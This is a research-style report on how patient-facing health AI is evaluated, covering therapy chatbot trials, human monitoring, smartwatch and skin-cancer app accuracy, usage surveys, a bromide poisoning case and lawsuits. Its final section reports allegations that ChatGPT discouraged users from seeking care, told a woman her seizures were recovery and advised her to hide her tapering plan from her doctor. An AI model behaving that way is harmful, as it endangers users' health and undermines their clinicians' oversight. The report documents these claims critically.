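Mental health is the area where trials of patient-facing tools most often measure patients' health, because people can report their symptoms from home on a standard questionnaire. The best-known of these trials tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver a form of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues describe recruiting 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

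According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Those figures compare users' symptoms with their own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and by 4.22 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale of 0 to 27. People without the chatbot therefore improved more than half as much as those who had it. The difference of 3.7 points is still a sizable effect, and only seven people withdrew.

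A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off looking for other help until their turn comes. All participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, said the improvements were comparable to those from outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial saw a therapist.

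Later trials used stronger comparison treatments, and the advantage shrank. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Limbic Care on 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. The team included researchers from Limbic, the company that makes the app. The control group got a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but symptoms improved by about the same amount in both groups. Anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided therapy sessions, though they may have been more motivated to begin with.

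An ordinary chatbot may do as well as one designed for therapy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ChatGPT and with no chatbot in 147 participants over three weeks. On one of two depression questionnaires, both chatbot groups improved more than the group with no chatbot. On the other, and on anxiety and well-being, the differences were not statistically significant. ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT on any measure, though with so few participants the trial could have missed a moderate difference between them. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

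*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* is a meta-analysis of such trials. Across ten studies with 1,301 people, it found a modest benefit for depression of 0.40 of a standard deviation (0.8 is usually considered large), though the size of the benefit varied a good deal between studies. It found no effect on anxiety across eight studies with 1,161 people. The Therabot trial found a benefit for anxiety of 0.84 of a standard deviation after four weeks, so Therabot's users may have been unusual in some way, or comparing it with a waiting list may have made the chatbot look better than it was.

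These trials are short, and a longer one can be hard to complete. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among people in London who were waiting for talking therapy from the NHS. Everyone received standard care, two in three also got Wysa, and the researchers followed them for 12 weeks. The funding was due to start in June 2021, but approvals and preparations took so long that the first patient enrolled in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. The researchers recruited for four and a half months instead of the planned seven because the money was about to run out.

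### What a human monitor adds

Trained staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them, and contacted the user if a reply was inappropriate. The Mental Elf reports that staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so this is about one intervention for every 1,000 messages, or one for every four users. If a product with a million users needed corrections at the same rate, its staff would have to make more than 120,000 in eight weeks.

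A trial like this measures the combined effect of the chatbot and its monitors. If a company then releases the chatbot without monitors, the trial's safety result may no longer hold, because phone calls from the staff may have kept some participants from harm. The same limit applies to the Boston study, where a doctor corrected AMIE's errors in a conversation after each chat.

A monitor can also change what people type. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their patients knew a doctor was watching, which probably made them less inclined to challenge AMIE with claims they had found on the internet. Such challenges can make a chatbot's answers worse, and at home a person can argue with it at length without a doctor watching.

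This difficulty is much smaller for tools used by clinicians. The clinical officers in Kenya and the radiologists in Sweden could overrule the software during the trials and will still be there in ordinary use, so the trials tested the software together with the people who check it. A patient-facing tool can have the same advantage if supervision is part of the product. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health for which a doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes. A trial of Mo with those doctors would be a fair guide to Mo in ordinary use, as long as the company kept them.

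Researchers can hardly run these trials without monitors when participants may be suicidal. Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's first author, told Dartmouth that the study team has to be able to intervene, possibly right away, and that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) also warns that such chatbots can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them. Leung and colleagues consider the evidence on general-purpose models too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use, particularly for diagnosis, crisis response and therapy.

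The trials of Limbic Care and ChatMind come closer to home use, since they relied on automatic systems to detect signs of a crisis and direct users to help. Neither trial raised safety concerns, but McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Their safety results therefore apply to people at lower risk, although people at higher risk can also download a chatbot.

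Researchers could still learn a lot about unsupervised use from monitored trials if they published every case in which a monitor stepped in, including what the chatbot had written and what the monitor did. Someone at home would have had no help in those cases. Not all of them would have ended in harm, and monitors may have missed other problems, but the list would give a rough idea of what goes wrong and how often.

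### The studies side by side

The therapy chatbot trials followed people for longer than the provider-side trial in Kenya did, and few people dropped out of the Therabot trial. The patient-facing studies are weakest on physical illness, where none of those described here compared patients' health with and without the chatbot.

| Study | Comparator | Main measure | Follow-up | People lost or left out | Who checked the output | Main result |
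|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, provider-side (Agweyu and colleagues) | Same record system without the software | Treatment failure | 14 days | 90 of 9,691 lost | Clinician, before acting | 2.2% against 2.0%, no significant difference |
| MASAI, provider-side (Gommers and colleagues) | Two radiologists without AI | Interval cancers | Two years | 19 of 105,934 | One or two radiologists | 1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000, not worse |
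| PreA, patient-facing with a clinic (Tao and colleagues) | Usual visit | Length of consultation; ratings by patients and doctors | Same day | 69 of 2,138 | Specialist, at the visit | 3.14 against 4.41 minutes |
| AMIE, patient-facing with a clinic (Brodeur and colleagues) | None | Safety stops; quality ratings | Eight weeks of records | 16 of the 114 who started | Doctor, during every chat | No safety stops |
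| Google's visit preparation, consumer tool (Tan and colleagues) | Plainer chatbot | Feeling prepared | Same day, and 14 days for a few | 5,158 of 5,960 | Doctors, for a sample afterwards | 73.8% against 57.0% |
| Therabot, patient-facing without a clinic (Heinz and colleagues) | Waiting list | Symptoms | Eight weeks | 7 of 210 | Staff, after each message | Depression score down 7.9 against 4.2 points |
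| Limbic Care, consumer tool (McFadyen and colleagues) | Digital workbook | Use and symptoms | Six weeks | 9 of 540 left out | Automatic filter | More use, similar symptoms |
| ChatMind, consumer tool (Kuta and colleagues) | ChatGPT, or no chatbot | Symptoms and well-being | Three weeks | 27 of 44 did not finish the sessions | Automatic filter | Better than no chatbot on one depression scale, no better than ChatGPT |

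## Studies of wearables and early-detection apps

The best-studied patient-facing tools for physical illness are probably smartwatches that look for atrial fibrillation (AF). AF is an irregular heart rhythm that allows blood to clot in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. It often comes and goes, and many people who have it feel nothing. Anticoagulant drugs make blood less likely to clot, which reduces the risk of stroke but increases the risk of serious bleeding.

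These alerts are easier to study than a chatbot because they detect a single condition, AF, which an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can confirm or rule out at the time of the alert. Regulators also review the alert as a medical device, so the maker has to produce evidence for it, and Apple could afford a very large study. These factors all favor studies of accuracy, which make up most of the research.

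### The Apple Heart Study

*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the Apple Heart Study, which Apple paid for. Over eight months, the study enrolled 419,297 people in the US who owned an Apple Watch and an iPhone and said they did not have atrial fibrillation. The alerts were turned on for every participant, so there was no control group.

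The watch shone light into the skin to measure the pulse. It took a one-minute reading about every two hours, or every 15 minutes after an irregular reading. If five of six readings were irregular, the wearer got an alert and an invitation to a video visit with a study doctor. The researchers then mailed the person an ECG patch to wear on the chest for up to a week.

| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
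| Enrolled | 419,297 |
| Got an alert, over a median of 117 days | 2,161 |
| Attended the first video visit | 945 |
| Were sent a patch | 658 |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 |
| Had AF on the patch | About 153 (34%) |

The figures for visits and mailed patches come from Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019). Only 21% of the people who got an alert returned a usable patch, so the researchers could not estimate what share of them had atrial fibrillation as precisely as planned.

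The best-known result is a *positive predictive value* of 84%. This term normally means the share of people given an alert who have the condition, but its meaning here is narrower. Of the alerts people received while wearing the patch, 84% coincided with AF on the ECG.

The share of first alerts that were correct is probably between 34% and 84%. People put on the patch an average of 13 days after their first alert, by which time a short episode would have ended, so the 66% whose patches showed no AF did not necessarily have a false alarm. The 84% is probably too high for a first alert because it comes from people who had another alert within a week, and they are likely to have AF more often than people who had only one. Some of those alerted should not have been in the study, since 15% of those who answered a survey 90 days later said they had AF before they enrolled.

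The study provides less evidence about the cases that the watch missed. MedTech Dive reports that 404 of the 929 alerted people who completed the final survey reported a new diagnosis of AF, as did 3,070 of the 293,015 people who completed it without having had an alert. The watch had therefore alerted only about 12% of the people with new diagnoses. This percentage does not measure how well the watch detects AF, since people reported their own diagnoses and some may have developed AF when they were not wearing it. Perez and colleagues said they had not designed the study to measure missed cases or false alarms.

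A similar study of Fitbit devices did compare their alerts directly with patch recordings. According to Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, the Fitbit gave an alert during the episode in only 67.6% of the people whose patch showed AF. They suggest that movement and short episodes explain many of the misses. Watches check the pulse only now and then, and generally not while the wearer is moving.

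The Apple Heart Study could not have shown whether the alerts prevent strokes. It had no control group, and comparing participants who got an alert with those who didn't would not help, because the atrial fibrillation that triggers alerts itself causes strokes. The participants were also mostly young. Fink notes that only 5.9% were 65 or older and 52% were between 22 and 39. Few people that young have a stroke in any four-month period.

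### Randomized trials of smartwatches

The Dutch trial EQUAL enrolled people at much higher risk. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 437 patients aged 65 or over, all with an elevated risk of stroke, to wear an Apple Watch for six months or receive standard care. Doctors found new AF in 21 patients (9.6%) with the watch and five (2.3%) without it.

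The first group received clinical review as well as the watch. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, patients recorded an ECG on the watch when they had symptoms or an alert. Two trained cardiac nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and took any suspicious one to a cardiologist. Of 37 patients with at least one recording first labeled as AF, 17 turned out not to have it. The team therefore corrected nearly half of the warnings before anyone started treatment. A person who buys a watch in a shop would have to arrange this review themselves.

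Every patient with AF in EQUAL started an anticoagulant, but the trial was too small to show whether this helped. One patient in the watch group had a stroke and another died of heart disease, while two in the control group had heart attacks.

The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) comes closer to measuring health. It covers patients recovering from ablation, a procedure that treats AF by destroying the small areas of heart tissue that set off the abnormal rhythm. Patients who monitored themselves with an Apple Watch had about half as many unplanned hospital admissions as those with standard follow-up (ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.82). They already had a diagnosis and a heart specialist, so the result does not apply to healthy people who want to know if anything is wrong.

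Johnson & Johnson and Apple ran the *Heartline* trial to find out whether the Apple Watch and an iPhone app could reduce the likelihood of stroke (Johnson & Johnson, 2020). *The Heartline Experience* reports that 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over enrolled, and that three in four were randomized to get a watch. The investigators were due to present the main results in March 2026. To persuade people to see a doctor after an alert, the trial also used reminders, health lessons and a points system, which ordinary buyers of the watch do not get.

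### Whether finding more AF prevents strokes

Trials of other heart monitors have already tested whether finding AF earlier prevents strokes, and their results conflict. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) reviews the three large trials in this table.

| Trial | Participants | Monitor | AF found, with and without screening | Effect on health |
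|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP | Swedes aged 75 to 76 | Handheld ECG, used for two weeks | More with screening | Slightly fewer strokes, deaths and other serious events combined |
| LOOP | People aged 70 to 90 at risk of stroke | Recorder implanted under the skin | 31.8% and 12.2% | Stroke or other clot in 4.5% and 5.6%, not a significant difference |
| GUARD-AF | Nearly 12,000 Americans aged 70 or over | Chest patch, worn for two weeks | 5.0% and 3.3% | Hospital stay for stroke in 0.7% and 0.6% |

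Even STROKESTOP, the most favorable of the three, prevented only one event for every 91 people invited. GUARD-AF is weaker evidence than its size suggests because the pandemic ended it early and few participants had strokes.

LOOP is the most informative for watches because its implanted recorder monitored the heart continuously and probably found far more AF than a watch would. The number of people on anticoagulants more than doubled, but the fall in strokes was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the extra AF may have been too brief to matter.

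Treatment also has risks. In the ARTESIA trial, people whose pacemaker or similar implant had detected short episodes of AF took either aspirin or the anticoagulant apixaban. Compared with aspirin, apixaban prevented about 4.6 strokes or other clots and caused about 7.7 more major bleeds for every 1,000 people treated for a year. A stroke can be much worse than a bleed, so apixaban may still be the better choice for many patients, but detecting AF does not guarantee a benefit.

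The Apple Heart Study was far from being able to detect an effect on strokes. If all 153 people whose patches recorded AF had taken apixaban and benefited as much as the ARTESIA patients, whose average age was 77, the drug would have prevented fewer than one stroke a year.

### Blood pressure alerts

In 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns people who may have high blood pressure. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, a machine-learning program analyzes 30 days of pulse data from the watch's light sensor and sends an alert if the pattern suggests high blood pressure. The watch does not measure blood pressure itself, and the alert advises the wearer to measure it at home for a week and talk to a doctor.

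Apple's validation study tested its high blood pressure alerts on more than 2,000 people and compared the alerts with 15 to 30 days of home readings from a blood pressure monitor. The *sensitivity*, or share of people with high blood pressure who got an alert, was 41.2%. The *specificity*, or share of people without it who got no alert, was 92.3%.

The chance that an alert is right also depends on how common high blood pressure is among the people who wear the watch, so the 92% figure alone does not mean that an alert is almost certainly right. Suppose that 1,000 people use a feature that catches 41% of cases and correctly clears 92% of healthy people.

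| | 10% have high blood pressure | 40% have high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 400 |
| Correct alerts (41% of them) | 41 | 164 |
| People without the condition | 900 | 600 |
| False alerts (8% of them) | 72 | 48 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 41 of 113, or **36%** | 164 of 212, or **77%** |
| People with no alert who have the condition | 59 of 887, or 7% | 236 of 788, or 30% |

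Both columns describe the same watch. In the first, most alerts are wrong because healthy people are so numerous that the 8% who get a false alert outnumber the true cases the watch catches. In the second, most alerts are right, but getting no alert is much less reassuring, since three in ten people who get none have high blood pressure.

A research letter in JAMA applied the same reasoning to the US population, using accuracy figures from Apple's study and a national health survey to estimate how common undiagnosed high blood pressure is at each age. According to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, an alert raises the probability of high blood pressure from 14% to 47% for adults under 30. For people 60 and over, an alert raises the probability from 45% to 81%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 34%. Across all adults who could use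 the feature, the positive predictive value is 69.1%.

These calculated estimates assume that the watch is equally accurate at every age. If it detects high blood pressure less well in young people, for example because their readings are only slightly raised, an alert would be weaker evidence that they have the condition than the estimates suggest.

Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* works through a similar example, in which 20% of people have high blood pressure and 56% of alerts are correct, but argues that the exact numbers hardly matter. Its more basic objection is that an alert may not make it any easier to see a doctor. High blood pressure does harm over many years, and a cheap arm cuff can already find it, so the alert is useful mainly if it leads people who would never have used a cuff to get treatment. Neither the validation study nor the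 JAMA letter tested whether it does.

### Why results from clinic patients mislead buyers

Researchers often test watches on patients who are already in a heart clinic. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* combines 26 such studies, with 17,379 patients. Their median age was 66.5, compared with an average age of 41 in the Apple Heart Study. About 11% of the patients had atrial fibrillation, and in one of the studies 11 of the 30 participants had it.

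Johnson and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 97% for watches that use a light sensor. Among 1,000 people of whom 11% have AF, such a watch would give about 107 correct alerts and 27 false ones, so 80% would be correct. If 1% had AF, which is closer to what a young group of buyers would have, the watch would give about ten correct alerts and 30 false ones, so only 25% would be correct.

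The real Apple alert partly avoids this problem because its designers meant it to give few false alarms. If it had wrongly alerted 3% of the people in the Apple Heart Study, that would have been more than 12,000 people, but the study recorded only 2,161 alerts of any kind. This design also makes the watch miss more cases.

Sensitivity can also differ between the clinic and the home. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial of two watches in people who had recently had a stroke. How well the watches detected atrial fibrillation (AF) depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the watch. AF is easier to detect in a patient who has it all day than in one who has it for 40 minutes a month and takes the watch off at night.

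### Skin-cancer apps

Skin-cancer apps use a photograph taken by the user to rate the risk that a mole is cancer. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a 2020 review in the BMJ by Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, found only nine studies, most of them small. Clinicians, not the apps' users, had chosen the moles and taken the photographs, so the studies did not test whether ordinary users would photograph the wrong mole or take a blurred picture.

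SkinVision, the app with the most evidence, caught 80% of cancerous or precancerous growths and correctly cleared 78% of the others. About a quarter of the growths in those studies were cancerous or precancerous, so roughly half of the app's warnings would have been right. If only 3% of the moles that people photograph at home were cancerous, about one warning in ten would be right.

A Dutch health insurer offered the SkinVision app free to its customers. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection evaluated in a population based setting* (Smak Gregoor and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of similar people who had not used it. Over a year, 6.0% of users and 4.6% of non-users had claims for cancerous or precancerous growths. For harmless growths, the figures were 5.9% and 1.7%. The app seems to have led to more diagnoses of cancerous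 or precancerous growths and a larger increase in visits about harmless ones. People were not randomized, so some of the difference may be due to users who were already worried about a mole when they downloaded the app.

Studies of AI for clinicians instead test whether the clinician's judgment improves. A 2024 meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, found that clinicians with AI caught more skin cancers and raised fewer false alarms than clinicians without it. Most of the evidence came from experiments with images, so it doesn't show that patients did better either. But a dermatologist can examine the rest of the skin and remove a doubtful mole for testing. The earlier skin experiment suggests that a dermatologist can also resist more of the AI's mistakes than an app's user can.

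### Harms that studies seldom measure

False alarms add up when people test themselves repeatedly. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* studied 3,820 people in Japan with high blood pressure who used a home ECG monitor for three months. The monitor reported possible atrial fibrillation (AF) at least once to 1,700 of them, but doctors who checked the recordings confirmed AF in only 220. If a device wrongly reported AF in 1% of recordings and the errors were independent, more than half of the people who used it daily would get at least one false alarm within 90 days.

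Researchers can count the extra care that follows an alert more easily than they can judge whether it was needed. In the Apple Heart Study's 90-day survey, 57% of respondents had contacted a doctor outside the study. Of these, 36% had more tests, 33% were referred to a specialist and 28% (about 220 people) started a new medicine. The survey does not show how many of them needed the medicine.

The extra tests can also use up capacity that other patients need. Johnson and colleagues calculate that if every smartwatch owner who got an alert wore an ECG patch for a week, clinics would have to analyze 31 million days of recordings. They think this capacity might do more good for people who have had a stroke, many of whom get less monitoring than experts recommend.

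*Overdiagnosis* means finding a condition that would never have harmed the person. It is a particular risk for young people with AF, because many have such a low chance of stroke that an anticoagulant would not benefit them, yet they still receive a diagnosis and perhaps years of check-ups. Researchers cannot tell which individuals are overdiagnosed, and can only infer that overdiagnosis occurs from trials like LOOP, where screening more than doubled diagnoses without clearly reducing strokes.

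Worry is even harder to find in the published results. Perez and colleagues recorded no serious harms related to the app, but that count would not include an anxious person who checks their pulse all night. T. Jared Bunch, a heart specialist on Heartline's executive committee, told TCTMD that doctors have to weigh the benefits of detection against the anxiety an alert can cause.

False reassurance may do the most damage, and studies that follow up only people who got an alert cannot detect it. The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension* warns that people who get no alert may skip a proper blood pressure check. As with the eye-screening device, a doctor can correct a false alarm, but someone with high blood pressure whose watch gives no alert has no reason to make an appointment. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to measure the blood pressure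 of people who never got an alert and ask whether they had skipped checks because they owned the watch.

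## Surveys, case reports and lawsuits

Researchers can follow up people who received a smartwatch alert, but only the user and the company have a record of a chatbot conversation. Most evidence about ordinary use therefore comes from surveys, and most evidence about harm comes from lawsuits and doctors' case reports.

### How many people use chatbots for health

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March. It found that 32% had used AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Far more had turned to a health professional (80%) or a search engine (68%).

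*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a similar figure from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter had used one to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

Older surveys found lower figures, but they also asked narrower questions.

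| Survey | Date | Use that counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 2024 | Chatbots for health information at least once a month | 17% |
| Pew, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* | October 2025 | Health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | Any AI use for health in the past year | 32% |
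| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Chatbots, ever, for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

Use seems to be rising, but it has probably not doubled since 2024, because someone who asked a chatbot about a rash once last winter would count in the last two rows but not in the first. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, finds the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

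The surveys also miss some use. Pew Research Center (2026) put its health questions only to people who said they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", so the 34% would not include someone who reads the AI summary above their search results but never opens a chatbot.

OpenAI counts messages instead of surveying people. According to its report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, and one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sends such a message each week. Combined with the 40 million a day mentioned earlier, this means the average person in that group asks about health on roughly 1.4 days a week. Message counts avoid errors of memory, but they don't show whether the sender is a patient, a nurse, a student or a relative.

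### Who uses them, and who then skips the doctor

Americans who use chatbots for health are younger, richer and better educated on average than those who don't. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. Among people with upper incomes, 48% did, compared with 28% of those with lower incomes.

Poorer people who use AI health tools more often have no easy alternative. In a KFF survey, 32% of users with household incomes under $40,000 said a major reason for using them was that they couldn't afford a health care provider, compared with 19% of all users. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%), but no more likely to have asked about their physical health.

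KFF found that 58% of people who asked a chatbot about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and that 42% of those who asked about mental health saw a mental health professional. If the rest of the physical health users did not follow up, they make up about 12% of US adults, or roughly 30 million people.

That number does not measure how many people missed care they needed, because many will have asked about a cold or a vitamin. Some of those who saw a doctor would also have gone anyway. KFF did not ask what people would have done without the chatbot, which a trial could estimate with a comparison group. A person who would otherwise have ignored a lump and one who would otherwise have phoned a nurse therefore give the same answer. The figure for mental health is also rough, since it comes from 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

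### What people can't report about themselves

Users generally rate chatbots favorably. In the KFF poll, 92% of those who had asked a chatbot about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, although only 19% were very satisfied. In the Pew survey, 47% of users called the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% called it not too helpful or not at all helpful.

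Like the satisfaction scores in Google's trial, these ratings are weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because people without medical training often can't recognize a bad answer. Most symptoms also go away without treatment, so a person whose chatbot wrongly told them to rest will usually recover and remember the advice as good. The few people seriously harmed by the advice may have died or be too ill to answer a survey.

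People's attitudes to AI in general also predict their behavior poorly. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), published in October, draws on the same June survey. It reports that 60% of adults are uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable, and that most want a human to review what AI does. Yet a quarter of adults were already asking chatbots about the cause of their symptoms, with no human reviewing the reply. This is partly because these are often different people. Only 21% of those who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited. Some people may also expect more of AI used by their hospital than of a chatbot they use themselves.

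*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help. Most respondents were judging other people's use, so the result describes the reputation of these tools. Trials of therapy chatbots are a better guide to their effects.

### What records of conversations add

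Conversation logs, unlike surveys and vignettes, show what people type. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by topic, without anyone having to read them. They classified 5.7% of messages as health, fitness, beauty and self-care. This is close to OpenAI's figure for health care, but the category would also include questions about face cream, so the share about illness must be smaller.

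In *"What's Up, Doc?"*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied about 11,000 health conversations, containing 25,000 user messages, from public collections of chatbot logs. People left out relevant context, expressed emotion and asked leading questions, which can push a chatbot into agreeing with them. Participants in the UK experiment also left out information, but since people do this in real conversations, the experiment's invented symptoms were not the only reason.

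The same numbers give an average of a little over two user messages per conversation. OpenAI's defense of ChatGPT Health relied on follow-up questions, but the typical person in this collection wrote too little to answer many of them. People who used the public websites behind these logs may differ from those who use ChatGPT at home, and chatbots change quickly, so findings from 2025 may be out of date.

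Companies can search far larger sets of logs for signs of danger. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. The logs end when people close the app, so they can't show how many of these people found help or whether the chatbot played any part in it.

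### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Doctors have to see a patient to learn what happened after the patient used an AI health tool. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known published case.

1. A man of 60 came to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness and said that he took no medicines or supplements.
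2. His blood tests showed an apparently very high level of chloride and other odd results, so the doctors admitted him. He told them that he distilled his own water and kept to a restricted diet. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water they offered.
3. Within a day he became more paranoid, began to see and hear things, and tried to leave. The doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug.
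4. With advice from poison specialists, the doctors suspected bromism, or poisoning by bromide. Bromide can fool the laboratory test for chloride, which explained the strange result. His bromide level turned out to be 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.
5. Once he was well enough, he explained. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and eaten it in place of salt for three months.
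6. He recovered with fluids and left the hospital after three weeks.

The poisoning is certain, because the laboratory measured it and he improved once he stopped taking bromide. The chatbot's part is much less clear, because the doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Nobody knows whether he said that he meant to eat the substitute, whether the reply included a warning, or whether he had already read about bromide elsewhere. Sodium bromide does replace sodium chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer could have been correct about cleaning but not about diet.

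The doctors tried to fill this gap by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't reproduce his conversation, since he may have worded his question differently.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits can provide the conversation missing from the bromide case, because the family or the user often has months of messages. But a complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. No court has yet ruled on the claims below.

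Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He says he spent months asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about worsening symptoms. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that, according to the complaint, the chatbot at first told him to see a physician but later stopped, and encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who wanted him to get care.

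The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* gives more of the alleged exchange. The chatbot allegedly called tenderness in Winters's groin "very likely another minor piece of the long story", urged him to stay in his recliner and described staying home as a form of worship. On July 13, 2025, clots blocked arteries in both his lungs. Such clots usually form in the veins of the legs or pelvis, so a doctor might have taken the tenderness seriously. Sitting still also makes clots more likely. Winters wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

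OpenAI answered that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as the only influence on people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she worried that her medication, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech as she prepared for job interviews. The complaint says that in January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to none in about 25 days. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), the chatbot allegedly sped up the reductions later, told her that her seizures were part of recovery, and advised her before a doctor's appointment not to mention the plan. She died about two weeks after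 the appointment, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Lamotrigine's label says to reduce the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so the 25-day plan was not unusually fast. The more damaging allegations are that the chatbot treated seizures as progress and helped to keep her doctor from finding out. Causation will still be hard to prove, since sudden death also occurs in people with epilepsy who take their medicine. But according to the complaint, the level of lamotrigine in her blood was far below the laboratory's range, and seizures raise the risk of sudden death.

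OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version that is no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after her probable date of death. It responded similarly to a suit over the death of Samuel Nelson, a student who, on the day he overdosed, allegedly got advice from ChatGPT on mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). Replacing a model may fix a fault, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside the company to test the version that a complaint describes.

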